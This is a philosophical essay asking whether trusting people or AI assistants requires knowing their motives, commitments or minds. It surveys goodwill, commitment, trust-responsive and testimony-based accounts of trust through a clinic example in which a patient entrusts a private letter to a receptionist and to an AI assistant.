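# Whether trusting AI systems requires knowing their psychological traits

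## What does it mean to trust without knowing the other's psychology?

Trust is an attitude that people (trusters) take towards those they depend on (trustees) for something that matters to them. Trustworthiness is the property of a trustee that makes trust in it well placed for a given task. As late as 1986, the moral philosopher Annette Baier complained in *Trust and Antitrust* of a "strange silence" on the subject in her tradition. Much of the work since then concerns what psychological traits a trustee must have, for instance whether it must wish the truster well or have a settled character. Psychological traits are lasting features of an agent's mind, including capacities such as the capacity for belief or for experience.

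People often trust others without knowing their psychology. Baier's examples include trusting a stranger's directions in a foreign city and falling asleep beside other passengers on a train. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) note in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that AI systems increasingly do work that only humans once did. People disagree about whether such systems have motives, beliefs or experiences. Can anyone justifiably trust a stranger or a machine without knowing such things about them? And should the trust end if a trait that the truster had assumed turns out to be missing?

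Suppose a patient has a letter from a hospital specialist containing a diagnosis she would not want her employer to see, and her own doctor needs the letter before Thursday. She gives a paper copy to a man at the clinic's front desk, whom she has never met, and asks him to get it to the doctor and show it to nobody else. That evening, as a precaution, she uploads the letter to the clinic's AI assistant, a program that can act on requests in ordinary language, and types the same request. She doesn't know the psychology of either one. The man may be kind, bored, or badly in debt to someone who buys medical information, and the assistant may or may not have something like motives.

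### Reliance and the further element

The patient relies on both of them. To rely on something is to act on the supposition that it will happen, which doesn't require certainty. The philosopher Richard Holton, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, holds that a person need only build the supposition into their plans. If the patient keeps her Thursday appointment on the supposition that the letter will be there, she relies on the man at the desk, even if she thinks there is only a 90% chance that he will come through.

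People also rely on alarm clocks and frozen ponds, and everyday English often calls this trust. In *Testimony and Trust*, Faulkner calls it the predictive sense of trust, which means relying on something and believing that things will turn out as expected. A skater who trusts the ice in this sense will be disappointed if it cracks, but has no grounds to resent it.

Most philosophers who write on trust take it to be reliance plus a further element, which they usually identify by how it is appropriate to react when the trusted person fails. Baier wrote that "the trusting can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed." Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been late and cross, but he would not have let them down, because they had relied only on his routine. She also describes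 a shop where someone has put poison in the food. Customers who have to eat may keep buying there, counting on new security guards to scare off the poisoner. They still rely on their fellow shoppers, or on their fellow shoppers' fear, but they no longer trust them. For Baier the further element is the trustee's good will, while rival accounts point to the trustee's commitment or the truster's stance.

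If the man at the clinic reads the letter aloud to a friend, the patient may feel betrayed, because she thought he ought to keep it private and did not merely predict that he would. If a burst pipe soaks his in-tray overnight, she has lost a letter but nobody has wronged her. This contrast between betrayal and mere loss is harder to draw for the assistant. If the assistant sends the letter to the wrong mailbox, she could fairly feel let down by the company that built it or the clinic that installed it. Whether she could feel let down by the assistant itself depends on whether it can owe anybody anything, and some philosophers deny that it can.

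Betrayal is a useful but imperfect mark of trust. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while half expecting him to abuse their trust, hoping the gesture will make him more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust, and when it fails, the parents are arguably disappointed but not betrayed. The reliance half of the formula also raises a puzzle. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* points out that practical reasons can support relying on someone but not trusting them. The patient may rely on the man and hand him the letter because no other desk is open, but that isn't a reason to trust him.

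### Trusting someone to do something

Few people trust anyone with everything, so philosophers tend to describe trust as a three-place relation, "A trusts B to do X", or in Baier's version, "A trusts B with something valued, C". *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of trusting a neighbour to water the plants but not to look after one's daughter. Similarly, the patient trusts the man at the desk to pass on a letter. She has not trusted him to explain the diagnosis, so he would not be at fault if he couldn't.

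The X in the formula usually leaves some decisions to the trusted party. A babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple, and paints it, has acted in an untrustworthy way however kind his intentions, because he took charge of more than the parents had left to him. A reader of Baier's essay objected that some trust involves no discretion at all, since a child whose parent sends him to post an important letter only has to put it in the mailbox. Baier answered that surprises happen, and that in Washington the mailboxes were sealed on Inauguration Day. A child who finds the mailbox sealed has to decide what to do. If the doctor calls in sick on Wednesday, the man at the clinic also has to decide whether to give the letter to the colleague covering for her, lock it in a drawer, or telephone the patient. The assistant's instructions may not cover the doctor's absence either.

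In her 1991 lectures, published as *Trust*, Baier treated this discretion as part of what separates trustworthiness from mechanical dependability. A man who has given his bank a standing order to send the same flowers for a birthday every year is entirely dependable about the flowers, but one could only ironically say that one trusts him to remember the birthday. If she is right, the trustee's psychology should matter more when the task leaves more to judgement. For example, delivering a letter to a named doctor takes much less judgement than deciding who else at the clinic ought to see it.

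Not everyone accepts that the three-place form is basic. The philosopher Lars Hertzberg, quoted in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance* (2025), insists that when he trusts someone "it is *him* I trust", and not certain things about him. An infant also seems to trust its mother without having any task in mind. Baier herself conceded that her account did not explain why there are people one would not trust with anything. These are serious objections to a general theory of trust, but they rest on cases of close relationships or enmity. The patient has dealt with the man and the assistant for about half a minute each, so she could reasonably trust either one only with a named task.

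It can also be unclear who B is in the formula. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) separates trust in an assistant from trust in its developers. It describes a user who thinks of her assistant as a friend who books holidays to her taste, when it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for preferential treatment. She is mistaken about the company at least as much as about the program. Similarly, the man at the front desk works for a clinic that hired him and can dismiss him, so part of what looks like trust in him may be trust in the clinic.

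### Three senses in which trust can be warranted

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three senses in which trust can be warranted. Trust is justified when it is rational for the truster, for example because good evidence supports it. It is well grounded when the trustee is in fact trustworthy. It is plausible when the conditions that trust requires exist. Those conditions are missing between people who feel only antagonism towards each other.

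Suppose the man at the desk wears a clinic badge and has just taken letters from three other patients. The patient's trust in him is then justified, and it remains justified even if the man stole the badge that morning, though it is misplaced. Now suppose another patient, late and flustered, hands his letter to the first person he meets in the corridor, who happens to be the doctor's secretary. His trust is well grounded because the secretary is scrupulous, even though he had no good reason for it.

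Psychologists Everett and colleagues draw a related distinction between an AI system's actual trustworthiness and the trustworthiness people perceive in it, and point out that either can exist without the other. Engineers can build a safe and reliable system, but they cannot program people's trust in it, because people form their impressions from whatever cues they notice. Perceiving a system as trustworthy does not by itself justify trusting it. A patient may find the assistant trustworthy because it has a friendly name, but the name is poor evidence of what the assistant will do with her letter.

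For an AI assistant, the first question is whether a program is the sort of thing anyone can trust. If it isn't, no evidence about its performance will justify trusting it, though the same evidence could still justify relying on it.

### What the trustee must be like and what the truster must know

Arguments about trust and psychology often run three questions together:

- What must the trustee be like?
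- What must the truster know, or at least believe, about what the trustee is like?
- What should change when the truster learns that an assumed trait is absent?

Requirements on what the trustee is like concern whether trust is well grounded, and sometimes whether it is plausible, while requirements on what the truster knows concern whether it is justified. When the truster discovers something new, the question is whether the justification she already had still holds.

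Even if people need certain psychological traits to be trustworthy, that does not by itself mean that others must know about those traits before trusting them. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that nobody is trustworthy without good will, and that a patient gives a letter to the man at a clinic's desk to post. If he has no good will, she has misplaced her trust, even if the letter arrives. But she did not need to know about his good will before handing it over. She relied on his badge, the queue and the fact that the clinic's post generally arrives. Evidence that something meets a standard need not show which of its features enable it to do so. A patient with an infection, for example, recovers only if her tablets contain the right antibiotic, but she can have excellent reason to take them without being able to name the compound.

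If the patient accepts that only people of good will are trustworthy, then judging the man trustworthy commits her to believing that he has good will. But that belief follows from her judgement, and she did not have to establish it beforehand. A patient who has never asked herself what trustworthiness consists of may have no such belief.

Baier's standard for reasonable trust is less demanding than her emphasis on good will might suggest. She writes that such trust needs good grounds for confidence in the other's good will, "or at least the absence of good grounds" for expecting ill will or indifference. The second condition is much easier to meet, and most strangers meet it. Later in the essay she calls trusting rational when the truster has no reason to suspect that the trustee has strong motives that conflict with the trust.

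*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* describes a more demanding position, on which the reasons for trust lie in the truster's belief that she knows or understands the trustee's mental states. The patient would then either have some such belief about the man, presumably that he is an ordinary decent person, or merely rely on him. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2024), in *AI and Trust*, requires much less. He distinguishes interpersonal trust, which concerns a friend's intentions, from social trust, which concerns strangers' behaviour and depends on the laws and security technologies that constrain them. Social trust requires no view of anyone's morals. On Baier's account, though, much of it would be reliance on other people's fear of the guards. The dispute over what a truster must know is therefore partly about how much of our everyday dealing with strangers counts as trust.

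Not knowing whether someone has a trait also differs from knowing that they lack it. In Baier's lectures, people have good enough reason to stop trusting someone once they learn that he does what they trust him to do only because he fears the consequences of being found out. They might still rely on him. So the patient may not need to know the man's motives on Monday, yet have reason to withdraw her trust on Tuesday, when a nurse tells her what they are. Withdrawing trust is also different from distrusting, since a person can neither trust nor distrust. She could stop trusting the assistant without suspecting it of anything, and keep using it while she phones the doctor's office to check that the letter has arrived.

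### The traits at issue

Published lists of the traits that matter for trust vary. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) quotes a definition from the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence that lists beliefs about benevolence, competence, integrity and predictability. Everett and colleagues use a broader division between performance trust, which concerns what a system can do, and moral trust, which concerns whether it is ethical and sincere. Consciousness seldom appears in such lists. The Prindle Institute (2024) observed, however, that some people already attributed consciousness, intentionality and understanding to AI, though it thought these claims were exaggerated. It is useful to distinguish six traits.

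| Trait | What it is | What it comes to at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The ability to do the task | Whether the trustee can tell which doctor the letter is for |
| Motive | What moves the trustee to do it | Whether care for the patient, pride in the job or fear of dismissal gets the letter delivered |
| Commitment | An undertaking or role that binds the trustee to the task | Whether the trustee has taken on the delivery as its job |
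| Stable character | A disposition that lasts across situations | Whether the trustee would be as discreet on a hectic day |
| Belief and desire | Taking things to be a certain way, and wanting some outcome | Whether the trustee takes the letter to be private and wants it kept so |
| Conscious experience | Having feelings and sensations | Whether the trustee feels anything at all about the matter |

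The answer need not be the same for all six traits. Competence is the easy case. It is hardly a psychological trait, since a lift has it, but the trustee must have it and the truster must be at least hopeful about it. A patient who learned that the man could not read would be foolish to leave the letter with him. Commitment lies partly outside the mind, because a role can commit a person who never thought about it. Philosophical accounts disagree about motive. It is hard to see why conscious experience should matter to delivering a letter, unless caring about someone, or being committed to them, requires feeling.

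The answers may also vary with the task. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* describes a user who asks an assistant for medical advice and comes to expect the kind of commitment to her health that a doctor has. If the patient asked the clinic's program what the diagnosis meant for her and whether to worry, she would be relying on much more than its ability to find the right mailbox.

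## Must a trustworthy agent have particular motives?

Philosophers agree that a trustworthy person must be competent and willing to do the task, but they disagree about whether it matters why the person is willing. The clinic's receptionist, for example, might get the letter to the doctor by Thursday because he feels for the patient, because he is proud of running an orderly desk, or because the clinic fired his predecessor for losing a letter.

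The answer also affects whom it is fitting to trust. *From Trust to Trustworthiness* compares trust with fear. Trust is a fitting response to trustworthy people, just as fear is to dangerous things. If trusting someone means being optimistic about her goodwill, then trust fits only people who have goodwill, and not someone who lacks it but has another motive strong enough to get the job done.

### Self-interest and the degrading employer

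The least demanding accounts are what the philosopher Karen Jones calls risk-assessment views. On these views, to trust someone is to judge that the risk of relying on them is low, and a trustee is trustworthy if he is willing to do the task, whatever his reason. If fear of dismissal makes the man at the desk 98% likely to deliver the letter, and kindness would have made him only 90% likely, then fear makes him more trustworthy than kindness would have. The patient needs to believe only that the man has a sufficient motive and that it will last until Thursday.

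Critics object that these views don't distinguish trust from reliance. A con artist who counts on a kind woman to give him money may rightly think the risk of refusal is low, but it would be odd to say that he trusts her. *From Trust to Trustworthiness* adds that social scientists use trust to explain why people cooperate and why some societies offer more economic opportunities than others. The concept can't explain much if it covers every kind of reliance, because the cases are too different.

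The political scientist Russell Hardin proposed a narrower motive in 2002. On his account, trustworthy people want to maintain their relationship with the truster, which gives them a reason to "encapsulate" the truster's interests, or count them among their own. For example, a mechanic who hopes to service a driver's car for the next ten years has a reason of his own to care about her brakes. The driver trusts him if she can reasonably expect him to care for this reason. The account suits people who know little about each other's motives beyond self-interest.

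The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to Hardin's account with the case of an employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well because he wants to keep them around so he can daydream about having sex with them. Since the women don't know about the daydreams, he can ignore their interest in not being objectified and still keep the relationship going by looking after enough of their other interests. Hardin's account counts him as trustworthy, but the women would surely disagree if they learned why they had their jobs.

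The case is less decisive if we ask what the employees trust their employer to do. An employee may trust him to pay her overtime, which he does, but she could not trust him to respect her. Yet if she learned his motives, she would probably feel that all his good treatment, including the overtime, had been false, and Hardin's account doesn't explain why.

### Goodwill, strangers and tricksters

Baier's account does explain it. On her view, a trustworthy person acts from goodwill, which means care for the truster or for what the truster has entrusted, and the employer has no goodwill. Her account also explains why people feel betrayed when someone they trusted fails them. They learn that this person did not care about them as they had supposed.

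Goodwill need not be the trustee's only motive. In Baier's example of the poisoned food, customers may rely on the shopkeeper's concern for profit to make him take precautions. They may also trust him to want them unharmed, at least as long as this doesn't cost him money. Similarly, the man at the desk could fear dismissal and still care whether the patient's letter arrives.

*'Trusting-to' and 'Trusting-as'* (Joshua Kelsall, 2022) describes cases that make such a motive seem necessary. In one, John tells a secret to Charlie, who he believes is a close friend. Charlie dislikes John and keeps the secret only because John is rich and well connected. John can rely on Charlie, but if he learned the truth he would be hurt and reluctant to trust him again. Two other cases come from *Dracula*. Renfield serves the Count out of fear and a desire for immortality, motives so strong that nothing could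 defeat them. Van Helsing stands by Mina and Jonathan Harker as a friend, though in some very unlikely situation someone might persuade him to abandon them. If trustworthiness were only reliability, Renfield would be more trustworthy than Van Helsing, which seems wrong.

Goodwill is harder to find in our dealings with strangers. In a case Kelsall takes from Jones, a visitor asks a passer-by for directions. She doesn't seem to presume that he cares about her, yet if he sends her to a dangerous part of town, where someone robs her, she could reasonably say that he betrayed her trust. Goodwill is even harder to find in one of Baier's own examples, in which we trust our enemies not to fire on us when we put out a white flag.

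Baier allows that the goodwill in question may be minimal, but it is hard to say what minimal goodwill is. In 1996 Jones held a goodwill theory herself and used the term broadly, to cover benevolence and conscientiousness as well as friendly feeling. She later gave up the theory. By 2012 she thought that a term this broad was "a meaningless catchall" for any positive motive, including motives that have nothing to do with the truster. Most strangers have no friendly feeling towards us. They may have goodwill in the broad sense, but to say that we rely on it is to say little more than that we rely on their having some decent motive.

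Other philosophers have proposed moral integrity as the right motive. The patient could then trust the man at the desk by presuming that he is committed to common decency, whether or not he cares about her. This account explains trust in strangers well. But thieves also trust one another, and one thief can betray another by keeping the whole haul, so it seems wrong to require a moral motive for all trust.

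Another criticism is that goodwill isn't enough. In Holton's example, a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill, which she really has, but he doesn't trust her. In a more ordinary case, trust is unwelcome. A woman may feel nothing but goodwill towards a neighbour and still object when he counts on her to drive him to the airport. Jones's 1996 theory therefore also required the truster to expect that the trustee will be favourably moved by the thought that he is counting on her. The neighbour has no good reason to expect this. The addition does less to exclude the trickster, who may invent a sick child so that the thought of his need will move his victim.

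Cogley offers a better answer to the trickster case. On his view, a truster believes that the other person owes her goodwill and will show it. The trickster does not think that his victim owes him anything. Cogley's clearest cases of trust come from relationships such as friendship and parenting, in which people owe each other goodwill, and he understands feeling betrayed as feeling that someone has violated such a relationship. His account fits John and Charlie much better than it fits the passer-by.

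### The truster's stance and expectations

Holton drew a different lesson from the trickster. In 1994 he argued that trust differs from reliance in the truster's attitude, not the trustee's motive. The truster takes the participant stance: she treats the trustee as a responsible person, toward whom she can feel gratitude or resentment, rather than as an object to be managed. Trusting him includes being ready to feel betrayed. On this account the trustee needs no particular motive, but he presumably needs the kind of mind that makes a person responsible for what he does, or the stance would be a mistake.

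Cogley argues that the participant stance doesn't solve the problem of the trickster, because a trickster can regard his victim as a responsible adult and might sincerely resent being called a liar. The stance also leaves it unclear when feeling betrayed is the right reaction. If the man at the desk fails to deliver the letter because he breaks his leg on the stairs, the patient may be ready to feel betrayed, but she would have no grounds for it.

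The philosopher Katherine Hawley raised the further problem that people can rely on each other within the participant stance without trusting each other. She imagines a partner who comes to rely on her to make dinner every night and treats her as a responsible person throughout. But he need not trust her to make dinner, and he may know that she would hate it to become a matter of trust between them. If she goes out one evening, he will be hungry, but she will not have betrayed him.

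Margaret Urban Walker's 2006 account builds on Holton's. She argues that taking the participant stance means holding people responsible, which involves having normative expectations of them. The truster thinks that the trustee ought to do what he is trusted to do, in addition to any prediction that he will. Walker does not require a particular motive. She lists goodwill, pride in one's role, an impersonal sense of obligation and "fear of penalties for poor performance" among the motives compatible with trustworthiness. The man at the desk can therefore be trustworthy even if he delivers letters only because he fears losing his job. Baier would say that the patient relies on such a man without trusting him.

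On Walker's account, whether the employer is trustworthy depends on what his staff may expect of him. If they may expect only fair pay and decent treatment, he acts as he should. If they may also expect him to respect them, he fails them every day, though they don't notice. Hawley objected that theories of this kind need to explain when such expectations are appropriate, and that they tend not to. For example, if Hawley's partner decided that she ought to make his dinner, he would have a normative expectation of her, but an unreasonable one, and the theory should be able to explain why.

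### Responding to being counted on

According to trust-responsive theories, a trustworthy person recognises that someone is counting on her to do something and finds that in itself a compelling reason to do it. Jones's later work takes this approach, as does the work of Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit.

*From Trust to Trustworthiness* explains why creatures like us might need the concepts of trust and trustworthiness. To count on something is to rely on it in a way that leaves one worse off if it fails to happen. People can count on a river to stay within its banks, but the river can't take this into account. A dog can anticipate what another dog will do and adjust its own behaviour. People who trade shares also try to predict what the others expect everyone else to do, but none of them relies on the others to care that they are being counted on. When a patient tells a clerk that her doctor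 needs a letter by Thursday, she relies on him to notice that she is relying on him and to treat this as a reason to act. People can use the words "trust" and "trustworthy" to pick out this kind of dependence and to encourage one another to respond to it well.

Trust-responsive theories allow a range of motives. According to Jones, a person could respond to trust out of love, duty or conscientiousness. But these theories rule out indifference and ill will, because someone who is indifferent to the patient is unlikely to see her reliance as a reason to act. The employer probably fails this test too, since he treats his staff well for the sake of his daydreams and seems to give little weight to their reliance on him. The trickster who invents a sick child expects his need to influence his victim, but he doesn't think that it ought to, so he lacks the normative expectation that McGeer and Pettit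 require.

These theories require the trustee to know more, because she can't respond to someone's reliance unless she is aware of it. Baier thought that people often trust others who don't know they are being trusted. The sleeping train passenger in her example trusts a neighbour who may never have thought about her. Defenders could reply that any adult knows in general that the people around him count on him not to steal. That is plausible for theft, but it stretches the idea of responding to a particular person's reliance.

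### Commitments without motives

Hawley's 2014 account makes motive irrelevant. She holds that trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. To be trustworthy in some respect, Hawley writes, "it is enough to behave in accordance with one's commitment, regardless of motive." Nor does trusting someone require believing that they will act because of the commitment.

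She understands commitments very broadly. They can be explicit or implicit, weighty or trivial, welcome or unwelcome, and a person can acquire one by occupying a role. The commitment need not be to the person who trusts. If a girl's friend has promised to take her home from a party, her parents can trust the friend to do it.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats an example that shows how commitments work. A man regularly eats the leftovers of a colleague who brings too much lunch because she misjudges quantities. He relies on her bad judgement, and he has no complaint if she brings less one day. But suppose they start to enjoy eating together, she tells him what she plans to bring tomorrow, and he says that he is looking forward to it. If she then brings nothing, he could reasonably expect an apology. Her motives and his appetite may be the same in both versions, but in the second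 she has led him to count on her. The same difference explains the dinner case, since the partner knows that Hawley has no commitment to cook for him. It also excludes the trickster, who does not believe that his victim has committed herself to paying him. It fits the stranger who gives directions, if we suppose that in agreeing to help he takes on a small commitment not to mislead.

Hawley also argued that a theory of trust should make sense of distrust. If trust is reliance on goodwill, distrust should involve expecting ill will, but people distrust careless colleagues who wish them well. On her account, distrusting someone means believing that they have a commitment but not relying on them to meet it. Jason D'Cruz replied with the example of a financier who buys insurance that will pay out if certain borrowers default. The financier believes that the borrowers have a commitment to repay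 and does not rely on them to do so, but it seems wrong to say that he distrusts them.

Andrew Kirton objects more directly by describing someone who trusts others to break a commitment. A navy veteran recalls that when his ship sank, he and many other enlisted men were struggling in the water while the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats. The rescuers, also navy men, had a duty to save officers first, but he trusted them to ignore it. They followed it, and he nearly drowned and felt betrayed by them.

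Hawley could reply that the rescuers also had an implicit commitment to help whoever was in most danger, and that the sailor trusted them to put that commitment first. This is plausible for a rescue at sea, but if we infer an implicit commitment whenever somebody feels betrayed, "commitment" becomes as much of a catchall as "goodwill" was in Jones's early theory. Kirton's own explanation, in *Matters of Interpersonal Trust* (2018), is psychological. It traces the possibility of betrayal to our need for secure attachments to individuals and for belonging to a group. On that view, the sailor felt betrayed because men of his own navy had treated his life as worth less than an officer's comfort. Walker's theory also fits the case, because the sailor thought the rescuers ought to save him, whatever their orders.

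False friends are another problem for the commitment account. Charlie, a false friend of John's, promised to keep John's secret and keeps it, so on Hawley's account he is trustworthy. Hawley accepted that her account seems poorly suited to explaining why this conclusion is so unattractive, but she thought that theories based on motives also had problems.

### Trusting someone as a friend or as a plumber

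Kelsall thinks that Hawley's account can explain the case if we add a social relationship to "A trusts B to do X". People always, or nearly always, trust someone within some such relationship, so the full form is "A trusts B to do X, as a friend" or "as a doctor" or "as a stranger". He calls the added part a trusting-as relation. The trustee needs the skills that the task requires and the motive, if any, that the relationship requires. The general theory of trust supplies any other requirements of trustworthiness, such as keeping one's commitments.

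John trusts Charlie as a friend. Friends are supposed to act from care for each other, so Charlie has to keep the secret because he cares about John, but his motive is different. Kelsall contrasts this with a devout Christian who vows to help a beggar. She has no particular goodwill towards him and acts from religious duty. The beggar knows this and can still trust her, because he trusts her as a Christian. If she turned him away when he needed her, she would betray him, just as a friend would. Similarly, a voter can trust a politician who has never heard of him to legalise gay marriage after she has promised it in her manifesto.

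The proposal also covers Renfield, who is a very trustworthy minion but could not be trusted as a friend. If he failed the Count, it would be a betrayal, and the Count takes it that way in the novel. Kelsall concludes that Van Helsing's trustworthiness is better in quality but less durable, in that more things could disrupt it. He adds that goodwill usually makes trust durable in practice, because a person who acts from fear stops being reliable when the fear goes. Dracula has to keep Renfield frightened and keep promising him immortality.

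A person who hires a plumber wants the leak fixed at the agreed price, without damage to the floor. She would not normally feel betrayed to learn that he worked carefully only for the money. But she might mind a good deal if he were also her brother and had told her he was helping because he was worried about her. The employer's staff trust him as an employer, and many people think an employer has a duty to respect employees as well as pay them. If so, Kelsall can explain why the employer's motive counts against him while the plumber's does not.

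One might object that the added relation is redundant, because "trusts him as a friend" could be short for a list of things one trusts a friend to do for certain reasons. Kelsall is willing to accept this. His main claim is that the relationship affects what the truster expects, which holds even if someone can write out the list. Another objection is that he adds motives to a theory that was supposed to do without them. He answers that in Hawley's account the task already determines what skills are required, so the relationship can equally determine what motives are required.

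A more serious difficulty is deciding what each relationship demands. Kelsall says that the beggar expects the Christian to act from faith, and that acting from duty is therefore a condition of her trustworthiness. Suppose she keeps her vow and the beggar gets his dinner, but she does it to impress her neighbours. Kelsall's reasoning implies that she has not been trustworthy, but it is far from obvious that the beggar would feel betrayed. The two people may also disagree about what their relationship is. These problems make the proposal less precise than it first seems, but it still explains more of the cases than requiring a single motive does. Clark (2024), in a doctoral thesis on trust in business, similarly argues that people are vulnerable to one another in different ways and that these call for different kinds of trustworthiness.

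### How much psychology the truster takes for granted

The accounts disagree most about motive. If Baier is right, the patient counts on the man at the desk to care about her or about her letter. If Hawley is right, she counts on him to do what his job commits him to, whatever his motive. Kelsall's proposal gives the same result as Hawley's here, assuming that being a receptionist doesn't call for a special motive, but it would give a different one if the patient had handed the letter to her sister. The examples of the stranger and the plumber suggest that the less demanding view is right for much of everyday life, though the examples of John and Charlie suggest that it is wrong for close relationships.

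An account can allow various motives and still require a sophisticated mind. A trust-responsive trustee may act from love or duty, but she must understand that another person's plans depend on her and be able to give this weight when deciding what to do. According to *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, dogs can't do that. Hawley's trustee needs no special motive but must be able to have commitments, and Kelsall says that inanimate objects cannot make them. Holton's trustee must be responsible for what he does. Only the risk-assessment views require nothing more than a motive strong enough to produce the act.

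Taking something for granted can also be more or less explicit. In her 1991 lectures, Baier describes the belief in the other person's goodwill and competence as usually implicit. Jones's early theory does not require a belief. On that theory, a man who lends his neighbour garden tools trusts her if he is optimistic that she will return them, whether or not he believes she will. This optimism is a feeling about her, and it can affect how he sees her without his forming a view about her motives. Hawley does require a belief, but it is mainly about the trustee's commitments, which a person can often learn from a job title or a promise.

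The table sets out what each account requires of the trustee and of the truster. It leaves out competence, which all of them require.

| Account | What the trustee's mind must be like | What the truster must believe or expect about it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Some motive, of any kind, strong enough to produce the act | That such a motive exists and will last |
| Encapsulated interest (Hardin) | A wish to continue the relationship, which leads the trustee to count the truster's interests among their own | That the trustee will see the truster's interests in this way |
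| Goodwill (Baier) | Care for the truster or for what the truster has entrusted | That the trustee cares; the belief is usually implicit |
| Goodwill (early Jones) | Goodwill in a broad sense, and a readiness to be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them | Optimism about the trustee's goodwill, with no belief required, and an expectation that the thought of being counted on will move them |
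| Participant stance (Holton) | Responsibility for one's actions; no particular motive | That the trustee is a responsible person, whose failure could be a betrayal |
| Normative expectations (Walker) | The ability to act as one should; no particular motive | That the trustee ought to do the thing, for whatever reason they do it |
| Trust-responsive (later Jones; McGeer and Pettit) | Awareness that someone is counting on them, which they treat as a compelling reason; no indifference or ill will | That the trustee will recognise the reliance and give it weight |
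| Commitment (Hawley) | The capacity to have commitments and act in accordance with them; no particular motive | That the trustee has a commitment and will meet it |
| Trusting-as, added to the commitment account (Kelsall) | As for Hawley, plus any motive that the relationship calls for | As for Hawley, plus that the trustee has any such motive |

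## Can trust be justified when the other's mind is unknown?

Even on the least demanding theories of trust, the truster must take something for granted about the other person, if only that he has a job to do and will do it. The patient at the clinic spent half a minute with the man at the desk, so she can't have verified much. In *The Sociology of Secrecy and of Secret Societies*, the German sociologist Georg Simmel (1906) argued that trust always involves a mixture of knowledge and ignorance, since we don't need to trust someone we know everything about and can't trust someone we know nothing about. He described confidence as a hypothesis about a person's future conduct that is sure enough to act on.

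### Between knowledge and ignorance

Simmel is right about one sort of full knowledge. Once the patient has watched the doctor open the letter, she no longer has to trust the man to deliver it. But knowing someone's mind is different from knowing what he has done. Simpson (2023), in *The Value of Trust*, mentions a daughter who trusts her father because she knows he loves her. This gives her a better reason to trust him, but she still needs to, because he remains free to let her down. Close supervision seems to threaten trust more than insight does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that beyond a certain point, the more people monitor and constrain someone, the less they trust him.

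The philosopher Lawrence Becker had another worry about how evidence might leave no room for trust. If people believe others, rely on them and feel sure of their motives only as far as the evidence goes, "trust" looks like another name for careful calculation. Simpson's description of trust suggests an answer. He takes the root of trust to be reliance on another person's free cooperation, rather than cooperation gained by threats, deceit or manipulation. The patient can weigh the evidence about what the man will freely do and still depend on his choice.

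Simmel's claim about ignorance reappears in an argument about the early Internet. In *Trust, Reliance and the Internet*, Pettit (2004) asked whether two people who have met only online can come to trust each other. On his trust-responsive view, a truster expects her open reliance to give the other person more reason to prove reliable. She might expect this because she believes either that he is trustworthy or that he wants her good opinion. Pettit denied that online contact alone could support either belief. According to *Trusting virtual trust* (2005), his reason was that virtual strangers lack all evidence about one another.

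Pettit would probably be right if they had no evidence at all, but few strangers are completely unknown. An online seller may have four hundred reviews, and the patient can see that the man at the desk is an adult who speaks her language and stands where the staff stand. Simmel himself observed that in many dealings people need to recognise only "the quite typical tendencies and qualities" of one another.

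Simmel also allowed for an exception, which he called faith in a person. This faith doesn't come from proof, and it may survive proof that the person is unworthy of it. If such faith exists, ignorance doesn't make trust impossible, though the trust may well be unjustified. Simmel suspected that even the most businesslike confidence contains some of this faith.

### Believing what a stranger says

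The patient asks the man when her doctor starts on Thursday, and he says eight o'clock. Is she justified in simply believing him? The question matters because people need more information than they can gather and verify for themselves, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The Stanford entry gives the example of a person's own date of birth.

Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought we may trust what someone tells us without knowing their character, as long as we have no reason to doubt them. He held that nature gives people a tendency to speak the truth and a matching tendency to believe what others say. His evidence for the second was how children behave. If people came to believe others by finding out how honest they are, small children would believe the least, since they have the least experience. In fact they believe almost everything, and experience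 later teaches them caution. An opponent could accept that people are like this and still ask whether the belief is justified. Reid compared testimony with perception, which we also rely on before we have any proof that it is reliable. If the comparison holds, it would be arbitrary to demand proof only of testimony.

C. A. J. Coady also defended trust as the default, in his 1992 book *Testimony*. He rejected the view that we believe testimony because experience has shown it to be mostly true. One person's experience is too limited to show this, he argued, because she has checked very few of the things other people have told her. He added that appealing to everybody's experience is circular, because we know about other people's experience mainly through their reports. Coady then imagined a community of Martians whose reports have no connection with the facts. A visitor could never learn their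 language, because she could not connect their word for "tree" with trees. So if we can understand a community's reports, many of them must be true.

This argument doesn't require a hearer to know the individual speaker's motives, but it supports trusting testimony only in general. The people of a town could describe their trees accurately and still lie constantly about money. A patient who knew only that most human reports are true would have some reason, but not a very strong one, to believe the man about Thursday.

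Tyler Burge argued in 1993 that a person may accept a message she understands unless she has stronger reasons not to. A message that makes sense presumably comes from a rational source, and one function of reason is to present the truth. She need not be able to state this argument, or even know who produced the message. One objection is that lying can be rational. Burge answered that a liar uses reason for his own ends and departs from its impersonal function of presenting the truth, so lying needs a special explanation that honesty doesn't. This may be too generous where people have much to gain by lying, as in used-car sales.

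Elizabeth Fricker thinks that such a default licenses gullibility. She argues that what a speaker says is a good guide to the facts only if the speaker is sincere and knows the subject. Many speakers are insincere or ill-informed, she says, and adult hearers can often tell when they are. Hearers who don't use this ability believe blindly. Fricker concludes that hearers must monitor speakers for sincerity and competence.

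Fricker's view still lets the patient leave much unknown. The patient has to judge whether the man means what he says about Thursday and is in a position to know it, but she doesn't have to judge whether he is honest in general or why he is being honest now. Jennifer Lackey's unusual speakers, who pass on truths they don't believe, raise doubts about requiring even this much sincerity. Fricker also doesn't require a conscious inquiry. The patient may monitor the man automatically and be able to say afterwards only that he seemed normal.

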